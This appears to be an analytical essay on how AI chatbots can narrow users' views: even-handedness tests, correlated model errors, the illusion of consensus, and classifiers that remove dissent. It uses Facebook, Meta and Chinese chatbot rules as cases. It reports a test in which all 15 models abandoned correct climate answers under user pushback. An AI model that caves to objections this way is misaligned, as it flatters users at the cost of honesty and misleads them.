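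OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. OpenAI's test checks answers for signs of slant, such as the model stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side of an issue or declining to engage. Anthropic's test gives the model pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposing political positions, and compares how well it responds to each.

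Comparing responses to paired requests is a good way to catch a model that writes a persuasive essay for one party and a half-hearted one for the other. A single answer would not reveal this, since an essay could be weak for reasons unrelated to the party. But equal treatment of two requests does not show that the requests cover the positions people hold.

A left–right comparison can miss a preference for the status quo. According to Anthropocene Magazine, the chatbots preferred the current course whether it was good or bad for the climate. This favours people who want more climate policy in the first case and their opponents in the second. A test that averaged over many issues could therefore find no lean to either side, although people who wanted change would be at a disadvantage on every issue.

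A language model used to grade the answers probably learned its idea of balance from much the same text as the model it is grading, so it may make the same mistake of treating an answer as complete because it contains the two usual sides. Developers could ask people who hold less common positions whether an answer mentions their view and describes it in a way they would accept. They could also ask the model each question twice, with the existing policy reversed the second time, as the Waterloo researchers did.

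### Whether asking for more is enough

Nguyen expects exposure to other views to burst an epistemic bubble, and a chatbot's user can usually get that exposure by asking. To test how much asking helps, Kirsten and colleagues requested a person as before, then followed up nine times with "Can you suggest a different person?" For every model, this produced more valid names than sending the original request ten times. Asking for ten people at once also helped, but less.

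Even so, the answers left much out. In a more demanding version of the test, the model received a list of all the names it had already given and was told to avoid them, up to 100 times. About one round in five added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated somebody on the list. Some models also named people who did not qualify. Qwen 2.5, a small and fairly old model, named Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

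A mistake like that is easy to spot, but a user who asks for another view on a scientific question may not be able to tell a neglected position from a false one. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports a University College London test, commissioned by UNESCO, in which researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers about the climate until all 15 models gave way. In eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection. Disputing an answer is different from asking for alternatives, but users will often do both at once. When a chatbot changes its answer after an objection, it may be adding something it had left out, or it may only be giving in to the user.

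The user also has to think of asking for other answers. Someone who has read a fluent, accurate answer has little reason to suspect that there are others, and people can't ask by name for a position they have never heard of. Asking for more is therefore most useful to people who already know the first answer was incomplete. When someone does suspect that facts are missing, a chatbot bubble is probably one of the easiest to break.

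Gaps in understanding are harder to fill. In *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, the philosopher Joey Pollock argues that a missing source doesn't really enter someone's bubble until they can interpret it. Even "There is milk in the fridge" can mean that there is enough milk for a coffee or that some has spilled on the shelf. Listeners usually work out which is meant from what they know about the speaker, the kitchen and how people use milk. Without this shared background, someone can follow climate scientists on social media, read every post in good faith, and still draw the wrong conclusions.

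Pollock therefore replaces Nguyen's fragile bubble with an elastic one. People can gradually stretch their bubbles by learning how others think and speak, but nobody ever gets out. This helps explain why some people who seem to dismiss a report may have misread what it implies.

But if a bubble is the limit of what a person can understand, as in the elastic picture, then everyone is in one, and the word no longer distinguishes people whose sources are unusually narrow. Pollock also argues from how communication works and gives no data on how often exposure fails. The strength of the argument probably depends on what the person is missing. A student who has heard only of Einstein needs only a name and a short biography to learn about another physicist. Someone who has always heard a moral question discussed in terms of individual rights may need much longer to understand the objections of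 a person who starts from family duty.

Chatbots could help with this slower work. On social media, Pollock notes, readers meet short posts by strangers and seldom have the chance to clear up a misunderstanding. A chatbot will explain unfamiliar terms and a writer's assumptions, and answer follow-up questions for as long as the reader likes. But the reader then gets the chatbot's version of the outsider's view, and the Wikipedia comparison suggests that English sources will often shape that version. An English speaker who asks how Argentines see the Falklands War may get a clear answer that rests mostly on what has been written about Argentines in English. It may be clear partly because English writers have already put the Argentine view into terms their readers share.

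## When many people ask the same model

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask a few friends. If they all agree, the answer seems well supported, but they may all have asked the same chatbot. Psychologists were studying how people judge this kind of agreement before chatbots became common.

### Four articles and one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 American adults made-up news articles about the Japanese economy. Four articles predicted that the economy would keep improving and a fifth predicted that it would not. One group read all five, each citing a different expert. A second group read five in which the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

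The team ran four more versions, each with 240 new people. The table shows how many points each kind of agreement raised confidence above that of the group that read one article on each side.

| Version | Four separate sources | One source, four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with readers asked to identify the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
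| News articles, only readers who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a high school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four versions, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was not statistically significant. Most readers could pick out the experts' names from a list afterwards, so they had not simply missed the repetition. A reader might reasonably assume that four journalists who chose the same expert had each checked her credentials. The student essays make that explanation less likely, because students could hardly have verified claims about Swedish tax.

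The bear case shows that people don't just count articles. Anyone can see a bear, so readers understood that four reports of one student's sighting counted as one sighting. It is harder to tell what repetition adds to an economic forecast.

A statistically insignificant gap doesn't prove that people gave both kinds of agreement equal weight. The study in the fourth row had only about 40 people per group, too few to rule out a real difference of several points. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the third version, readers seemed to discount the repeated expert a little.

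Later experiments found the same weakness, but not in everyone. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts. Most were no more persuaded when the people who agreed had used different sources than when they had relied on the same ones, though some found independent agreement more persuasive. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts supporting genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, only posts citing new experts raised it further. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, found the same pattern.

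People can therefore learn to discount a repeated source, but every post in those experiments named its expert. A friend who passes on a chatbot's advice may not mention the chatbot, and will probably reword the advice.

### What five friends' agreement is worth

Suppose you think a yes-or-no question is equally likely to go either way, and five friends, each right 70% of the time, all say yes. If they worked it out separately, each friend's yes is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely if yes is correct as if no is. Multiplying the five ratios gives odds of about 69 to 1, so you should be 98.6% confident. If all five repeated the answer of one model that is right 70% of the time, you should be only 70% confident. Nguyen uses the term "bootstrapped corroboration" for treating the second case as the first.

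Nguyen's two main examples, the stack of identical newspapers and the advisers someone picked because they favour the Paleo diet, match two ways of misreading a chatbot. Friends who repeat its answer are like copies of the newspaper. People who chose an assistant because it shared their politics, and then feel reassured when it agrees with them, are like the Paleo eater. Nguyen adds that we should also discount the advisers' agreement on whatever follows from the beliefs used to choose them, so the Paleo circle's agreement that people should avoid bread adds as little support as its agreement about the diet.

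However, people who copy a view from a source can still add weight to it if they had good reasons for trusting the source, as with the climate scientists mentioned earlier. Nguyen takes this point from Lackey and another philosopher, David Coady.

The same arithmetic shows how much they can add. Suppose each of the five friends knows enough to catch a wrong answer from the model 30% of the time, independently of the others, and never rejects a right one. The chance that the model is right and all five pass its answer on is 70%. The chance that it is wrong and all five still pass its answer on is 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or 5%. If all five give you the model's answer, you should then be about 93% confident in it. Each friend's agreement adds evidence because they might have rejected a wrong answer. A friend who chose the model for its good record also gives you a reason to trust it in general, but that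 reason doesn't grow with each answer they forward.

Too much agreement can sometimes reveal that advisers share a source. Five independent friends who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 17% of questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". This shortage is evidence that the advisers are not independent only after allowing for easy questions, on which everyone tends to be right. They also show that good panels often disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

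People seem to find unanimity reassuring whether or not it is a sign of accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people saw the answers of a panel of AI advisers before giving their own final answer. When all five advisers agreed, people agreed with them 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser dissented, agreement with the majority fell to between 79% and 90%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI system that combined several kinds of input and showed users whether its parts agreed. The system was right 75% of the time either way, but people followed its advice more when the parts agreed.

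### The effective number of advisers

Advisers can make similar mistakes without copying each other. Suppose n advisers each estimate a number, such as next year's inflation. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the group's average then has a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

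If the advisers were independent, it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With 100 advisers and a correlation of 0.6, this is 100/60.4, or about 1.7. Ten such advisers are already worth about 1.6, and no number of them can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 1.67.

Researchers have found correlations of about this size between language models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

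Larger commercial models may be no better. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even models with no shared flaws would show some correlation.

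### Whether a second model gives a second opinion

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement on right answers would reveal little, because two good models will often both be right. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

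Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. It is more worrying that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who checks one top model's answer against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been weak candidates, but an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

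Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but that answer often lost the vote.

Models still disagree fairly often. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. If two models disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check further. If they agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experts, so a second model is more useful for raising doubts than for settling them.

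Similarity is harder to measure on questions with no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meaning of their responses with a standard similarity score. Responses from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, where 1 means identical. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of responses were about weaving.

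Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Responses to unrelated requests score near 0.1, but any two responses about time share a subject and a format. Even when responses to the same request expressed different ideas, the typical score was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river. Neither team asked people for metaphors, so we can't tell from these studies whether people would be more original.

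The evidence about values is mixed too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 dilemmas, scored how their choices reflected ten basic values, and reported correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. But the average choices of its 47 human participants also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' choices, so this measure hardly distinguishes the models from the average person either. Individual people varied much more than the models did. However, *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. How similar models' values look probably depends on whether researchers compare overall profiles or single verdicts.

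### Surveys, juries and public consultations

Shared advice affects a survey differently depending on what the survey is for. When pollsters want to know what people think, an opinion that someone took from a chatbot counts in full, because it is still that person's opinion. But if officials treat the majority as evidence that a policy would work, they should care how many people judged the policy for themselves.

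Some respondents may also submit an assistant's answer without holding the view themselves. Suppose the public is evenly split on a new tax, and 30% of respondents, drawn equally from both sides, paste in an assistant's answer in favour of it. The survey will show 65% support. Surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,000 won't correct this, because the share of pasted answers would stay the same.

When jurors voting on a question of fact all ask the same model, the jury loses accuracy rather than representativeness. If 11 jurors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 92% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all 11 follow one assistant that is right 70% of the time, the jury is also right 70% of the time. On a question the assistant usually gets wrong, the jury will be unanimous and usually wrong. Real jurors also argue with one another,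 which could expose a bad answer if at least one of them has a reason to doubt it.

People who respond to a public consultation contribute arguments as well as votes. If 5,000 of them ask the same assistant to help with their objections, officials may receive one set of objections 5,000 times. The number of responses is still evidence that many people cared enough to write, but it doesn't make the objections any stronger. The bigger loss may be the objections that nobody sends because the assistant didn't suggest them. When an AI company consults the public about its model's values, participants who draft their replies with that model may repeat the defaults the company gave it. The company would then be counting its own defaults as public opinion, and this double counting can build up over repeated rounds.

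These effects are plausible, but it is hard to say how large they are. Spiro looked for one of them among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but after allowing for the crowd's movement towards the true outcomes, Spiro could not detect any remaining influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. People who answer a consultation on an unfamiliar subject might copy much more.

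### What disclosure and sampling could correct

Organisers could ask participants whether they used an assistant, which one, and whether they had formed a view beforehand. Some people will forget or conceal this, so a better method is to record each person's view before they consult anything and again afterwards. Comparing the two shows how the advice changed their views. Organisers can also use the first answers as evidence that the assistant didn't influence during the exercise, though those answers will still reflect what people learned from it in earlier months.

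Organisers could also assign some participants at random to work without an assistant and others to work with different assistants. Comparing people who chose to use an assistant with people who didn't would mix up the assistant's influence with people's reasons for choosing it. If the randomly assigned groups reach different conclusions, the organisers know that part of the result depends on the tool.

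Using several assistants works only if their mistakes differ. In one example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a panel from several model families, with an average accuracy of 72%, got a question right, while a panel of the strongest models, averaging 81%, got it wrong because nearly all of its GPT models made the same mistake. This is only one example, but it suggests that organisers should choose assistants partly for how little their errors overlap.

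Telling readers that many responses share a source may not be enough, since Yousif and colleagues found that people gave repeated sources too much weight even after identifying them. Explaining where the agreement came from may work better. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports that Connor Desai's team reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had drawn their conclusions from evidence. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises doctors to count a second AI agent's agreement as a second opinion only if that agent re-examines the source material and adds something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim.

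Questions of value need different treatment. Sasahara and colleagues apply their methods for combining answers only to questions that have a true answer, and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. Discounting similar submissions can also hide it. Someone who struggles to write in the official language may use an assistant to express a view they have held for years, and the result may read like a thousand others. An official who throws it out for that reason has dismissed a sincere view because of its wording.

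## Dissent classed as unsafe by Facebook and by Chinese chatbot rules

Social media companies and AI developers handle too much text for people to read, so they use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "acceptable". A classifier can dismiss a sincere view thousands of times a day because of its wording, without anyone reading it, and the people who hold the view may never find out.

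### How a harm classifier works

A company first writes a policy defining what counts as harm. People then label sample posts as breaking the policy or not. Engineers train a classifier to predict these labels, so that it can score any new post, say from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the posts labelled harmful. The company also chooses thresholds for acting on the scores. It might delete posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to human moderators.

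A mistake can enter at any of these steps. If the policy calls an opinion harmful, a more accurate classifier will remove more of the posts that express it. If the labellers share one outlook, they may mistake an unfamiliar view for hostility, and the classifier will learn the same mistake. The classifier may also learn to rely on particular words, and so give similar scores to a post insulting a minority and a post complaining about the insult.

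The threshold determines how many acceptable posts the company removes for each harmful one, and that number can be high when harmful posts are rare. Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that in three weeks of March 2022 only about 0.1% of American views of Facebook content about COVID-19 were of content that broke its rules on harmful misinformation. The estimate appears in *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, a 2023 opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation.

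Suppose a classifier catches 90% of rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 out of 100,000 posts break the rules, it will flag 90 posts correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flagged posts will not have broken any rules. Meta's estimate probably misses posts that it removed before anybody saw them, so harmful posts may be more common among those a classifier checks, but the problem remains whenever they are a small fraction of the total.

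A chatbot's developer can run a classifier on users' messages, on the model's answers, or on the text that will train the next model. Users usually notice when the classifier blocks a message or an answer, because the chatbot refuses or breaks off. When it removes training text, users see no refusal, but the next model is trained on fewer examples of the removed view and may describe it badly or leave it out. Developers can also filter the ratings and consultation replies they use to learn what the public wants.

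### When an objection resembles a violation

Value dissent is sincere disagreement with the values of a system or community. It differs from factual error and from abuse, but people often mix the three in one sentence.

In its COVID-19 rules, Meta tried to separate opinions from false claims. It allowed political judgements such as "vaccine companies just want to line their wallets", as well as jokes, personal experiences and questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" But it removed claims that social distancing did not help prevent the spread of the virus. A post saying "keeping children apart does no good, and it's cruel" would combine a factual claim of the kind Meta removed with a moral objection of the kind it allowed. A classifier that gives the whole post one score can't remove the claim and keep the objection.

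People who express themselves differently from the labellers probably run the greatest risk. Saiph Savage, a computer scientist, told the Board that Indigenous communities had spoken differently about treating COVID-19 because of their religious beliefs, and drew attention to how removals and penalties affected them. In January 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, mentioned reports that Meta's moderation mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Such reports show that these mistakes occur, but not how often.

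Human moderators don't always catch mistakes. Meta trained classifiers for its COVID-19 policy in 19 languages, but did not translate its internal guidelines into the languages its moderators worked in, because it updated them constantly and thought translations would lag behind. The Oversight Board cited an independent assessment that attributed some wrongful removals of Arabic posts to moderators' poor language skills.

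### Facebook's ban on calling the virus man-made

In January 2020, Facebook set three conditions for removing false health claims, which Meta (2022) described when it asked the Board for advice. There had to be a public health emergency, and health authorities had to say both that the claim was false and that it could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. Before the pandemic, the company had never removed whole categories of false claims worldwide.

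On 8 February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to its list of claims it classed as misinformation. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, announced the change in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page he kept updating through the pandemic. He described the newly listed claims as "debunked" and said that Facebook had consulted leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Groups and accounts that repeatedly shared these claims could be removed from the platform.

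The claim did not meet the condition about harm. Rosen's other examples were false claims about vaccines, and people who believed those might refuse vaccination. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory has as much reason as anyone to avoid catching it. That belief might make someone distrust vaccines made by scientists, but the link is indirect, and acting on it would justify removing almost any criticism of scientists. Beliefs about the origin can also lead to hostility. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a non-profit group, told the Board about the "scapegoating" of Asian Americans for bringing the virus to the United States. Facebook could deal with that hostility under its hate speech rules without banning a theory about the virus's origin.

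It soon looked doubtful that the claim met the condition about falsity, too. The day after Facebook's announcement, the leader of a WHO team visiting Wuhan said it was very unlikely that the virus had escaped from the city's virology institute. But four days after the ban began, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses remain open" (Euronews, 2021). He said much the same about the team's full report in March, in remarks republished by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Facebook kept removing the claim until 26 May, when Rosen cited "ongoing investigations into the origin" and consultation with health experts.

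A virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made, since researchers may have collected it from a bat. Facebook's public rule covered only the theory that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, but an internal email described what the company had been removing as the "Wuhan lab leak theory". If Facebook's own staff confused the two theories, a classifier could easily do so too, because posts about them share most of their vocabulary. Outsiders couldn't check how many posts of either kind Facebook removed, because Meta's quarterly enforcement reports contained no figures for its misinformation policy.

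That email comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a staff report by the committee's Republican majority. The report is partisan, but it quotes internal Facebook messages. In June 2021, staff told the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that they had started removing the theory after public pressure and "tense conversations with the new Administration", and they called the outcome bad. A month later, another executive asked why Facebook had removed the claim. His team answered that it had been under pressure from the administration and others to do more, and said, "We shouldn't have done it."

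The committee concludes that the Biden White House coerced Facebook, but its evidence about the ban on claims about the origin of the virus doesn't fully support that conclusion. The messages it quotes about the ban contain no White House request to remove such claims, and the report itself says that Facebook acted "preemptively". White House officials were pressing the company hard about vaccines, and Facebook seems to have banned the origin claim to show that it was doing more. That would explain why the claim fitted the company's own conditions so poorly.

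The lab-leak theory may still be false. WHO (2025) reports that its advisory group of 27 experts thinks the available evidence favours natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. China has not shared much of the information the group requested, including genetic sequences from early patients, and Tedros says a laboratory leak must remain under consideration. Facebook was wrong to treat an open question as settled, and would have been wrong to do so even if its expected answer had proved correct.

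The ban may also have helped the people it was meant to weaken. Anyone who believed that powerful institutions were hiding the origin of the virus would have expected a large company to delete posts about it. Boudry and Hofhuis describe this pattern in conspiracy theories, which predict their own suppression. People at the Board's North American meetings raised a similar worry, that inconsistent removals could confirm existing conspiracy theories.

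### What could have ended the ban sooner

Zuckerberg had asked his staff to review the decision later in the year. The Board later advised Meta to review every listed claim at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months. A three-month review would have fallen on 8 May, only 18 days before Facebook lifted the ban anyway. A review triggered by events would have come much earlier. Facebook had relied on health authorities to identify false claims, so it should have reviewed this one as soon as the head of the WHO said that the question was open, 103 days before the ban ended.

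Keeping more of what the authorities said would also have helped. Meta usually spotted a claim on its platforms and then asked a health authority about it. In one exchange, the company asked whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could make people refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim, but that cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, had been reported after vaccination, especially in young males. If a list records only that the heart attack claim is false, it omits the warning about myocarditis, and a classifier trained on the list may then remove accurate posts about heart inflammation.

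Appeals would have done little to end the ban. According to the Oversight Board, Meta had taken down 27 million items under its COVID-19 policy by July 2022 and restored 1.3 million after appeals. That is about 5%, but it is not an error rate, because not everyone appeals and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity. Reviewers also decide appeals by whether a post broke the rule, so a careful reviewer would have upheld the removal of a post stating that the virus was man-made.

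The Board recommended that Meta give people a way to challenge the rule, keep a public log of changes to its list of false claims, and hear from scientists who disagreed. It also wanted Meta to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence at the last review. By the time of the Board's opinion, Meta had not asked the health authorities to reassess the 80 claims then on the list, although it believed that the pandemic had changed a great deal.

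### Meta's rules on immigration and gender

Facebook could point to new investigations when it changed its mind about the origin of a virus, because that is a factual question. Its reasons for loosening its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025 were different. Zuckerberg said that Meta would remove restrictions that were "out of touch" with mainstream discourse on topics such as immigration and gender, and Fortune (2025) reported that he saw recent elections as a catalyst.

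Meta's new rules allow people to allege that others are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta gives political and religious debate as the reason (Schneider, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, 2025). Meta also removed its bans on calling women "household objects", Black people "farm equipment" and transgender or non-binary people "it" (The Star, *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions*, 2025).

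Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. This is a good argument for allowing political positions. If legislators are debating whether to admit fewer immigrants, a platform that removes posts supporting this has classed one side of a live political dispute as harmful. But the argument does little to justify letting users call a person "it", which states no position on any policy. Meta could have opened the debate and kept the ban on that insult. Sarah Kate Ellis, president of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, said the rule changes made Meta's platforms unsafe.

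Mainstream discourse is also a bad test of which opinions to protect, because people with an unpopular objection gain protection only once most others agree with them, which is when they need it least. Much public discussion takes place on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta's earlier rules had already influenced the mainstream discourse that the company later consulted.

Evidence about harm would have been a better guide. In its old text, Meta said that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and mentioned offline violence, but Schneider found that the company deleted both. Evidence that removing insults does not reduce violence or fear would be a reason to relax the rule, and a rise in violence after Meta relaxed it would be a reason to restore it. Because the rules no longer mention these harms, readers cannot tell what evidence would count against the rules. EFF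 generally welcomed the move towards freer speech, but hoped that Meta would apply it uniformly and not just to "hot-button U.S. political topics".

### Required values in Chinese chatbots

Meta adjusted its rules to what it took to be public opinion, whereas China's government prescribes the values itself. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony as well as equality and the rule of law. The same provision forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image, along with content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It may therefore cover a peaceful argument for multi-party elections as well as an incitement to murder.

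A later security standard turns these requirements into tests. Developers must prepare questions that the model should refuse and others that it should answer. The standard sets a minimum refusal rate for the first group and a maximum for the second. The maximum is a sensible precaution, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything, but it protects only the questions that someone has chosen to put in the second group. If a developer decides that the model should refuse a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, each refusal counts as a success, and the test cannot show that the decision was wrong. The rules apply to users' messages and training data as well as answers, so they cover every point at which a classifier can act.

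Counting refusals can understate the effect of such rules, because a model that gives the official account of an event has not refused to answer. Researchers would need to ask models from several countries the same questions, in Chinese and in English, and compare what the answers leave out. The differences would still reflect the training text and each developer's caution as well as the law.

Facebook's ban ended partly because people outside the company could keep arguing about the origin of the virus, and Congress later published the emails. Criticism of a required value is less likely to get a restriction lifted. If the rules class that criticism as harmful, the filter removes the objections that might persuade anyone to change the rules. This makes the system self-sealing, even if the censors don't believe the official doctrine.

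### How filtering can shrink the dissent it measures

Suppose 1,000 people reply to a consultation about how an AI system should behave, and 200 object to its current values while 800 approve. None of the replies is abusive, but a classifier removes 60 of the objections (30%), because angry complaints resemble abuse, and 8 of the approving replies (1%). That leaves 140 objections among 932 replies, so measured dissent is 15% instead of 20%.

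The organisers might not notice anything odd, because the classifier has removed less than 7% of the replies. The amount of filtering matters less than how unequal it is. If the classifier had removed 30% of both groups, measured dissent would still have been 20%.

If public opinion follows the published measure, so that only 15% of people object by the next consultation, the same classifier produces this sequence.

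| Consultation | Actual dissent | Measured dissent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 11% |
| Third | 11% | 8% |

Each consultation multiplies the ratio of objectors to supporters by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so the ratio halves every two rounds. After ten rounds, measured dissent would be below 1%.

It is an assumption that actual opinion follows measured opinion. It could do so if people kept quiet because they thought few others agreed, or if developers trained a model on the filtered replies and the model then rarely mentioned the objection to its users. Dissent could also grow, because people who realise that somebody is discarding their replies may become angrier and recruit others. If opinion does not respond, the measure stays at the same wrong figure, 15%. If opinion moves only halfway towards the measure, actual dissent falls to 17.5% and the next consultation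 reports 13%.

### The case for filtering, and how to catch its mistakes

A platform or consultation without any filter would also lose voices, because people leave places where others threaten them and a fraudster with a thousand fake accounts can drown out real users. False health claims can also lead to deaths. In June 2019 Facebook removed misinformation about polio vaccines in Pakistan after deadly attacks on health workers, which health authorities linked to such claims. That December it removed nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a severe measles outbreak. In both cases, the authorities connected particular falsehoods to a danger people were already facing, which nobody did for the theory that the Covid-19 virus was man-made.

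Milder measures have limits. Fact-checkers never reached the vast majority of posts in their queue, and they could not review posts by politicians, who were prominent sources of misinformation. Meta's research found that its general COVID-19 labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation. Warning screens worked better on posts that fact-checkers had rated false or altered. In the 90 days to early December 2022, only 10% of Facebook users who saw such a screen uncovered the post, though 43% did on Instagram.

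The Board concluded that Meta was justified in removing dangerous falsehoods while the global emergency lasted, partly because the company insisted on a single worldwide policy. This seems reasonable for claims such as that drinking bleach cures the virus. But the evidence that removal worked is limited. Some experts told the Board that misinformation had fallen substantially after removals began, but Meta had no figures on how common it was before and after. The Board also insisted that emergency measures be temporary, and Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reports that the company later dropped the policy in the United States and other places where the emergency was over.

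One safeguard is to score harm and dissent separately. A classifier could mark a consultation reply as abusive and also record that its author objects to the policy. The organisers could then delete the insult, or keep the reply away from other participants, and still count the objection. Similarly, a platform could show disputed factual claims less often and attach a note on the evidence. In June 2021, after the ban had embarrassed them, Facebook's staff were planning such a change for repeatedly fact-checked claims.

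Appeals can correct a classifier's errors in applying a policy, provided that people know their words were removed and a different person reviews the decision. People who object to the policy itself need a separate way to complain. Filters on training data offer neither appeals nor a way to complain, since writers don't know that a developer has discarded their text.

Outside auditors can examine the discarded text instead. In the consultation example, 60 of the 68 deleted replies were objections, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about 18. That imbalance should prompt the auditors to read the replies closely, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because in another consultation the objectors might have been more abusive. If the replies are sincere, the organisers can restore them, or use the estimated drop rates to correct the result from 15% to 20%. The auditors should include people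 who hold the minority view, because labellers who mistook anger for abuse once are likely to do it again.

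## Grok's instructions about the press, and Grokipedia

In 2025, xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns, gave its chatbot Grok standing instructions about which sources to distrust. Later that year it had Grok write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Of the AI systems described so far, Grok comes closest to discrediting outsiders the way an echo chamber does.

### What xAI told Grok about its sources

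A system prompt is the set of instructions a company places before every conversation with a chatbot. Users don't normally see it, though xAI makes Grok's public. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing the prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full model update.

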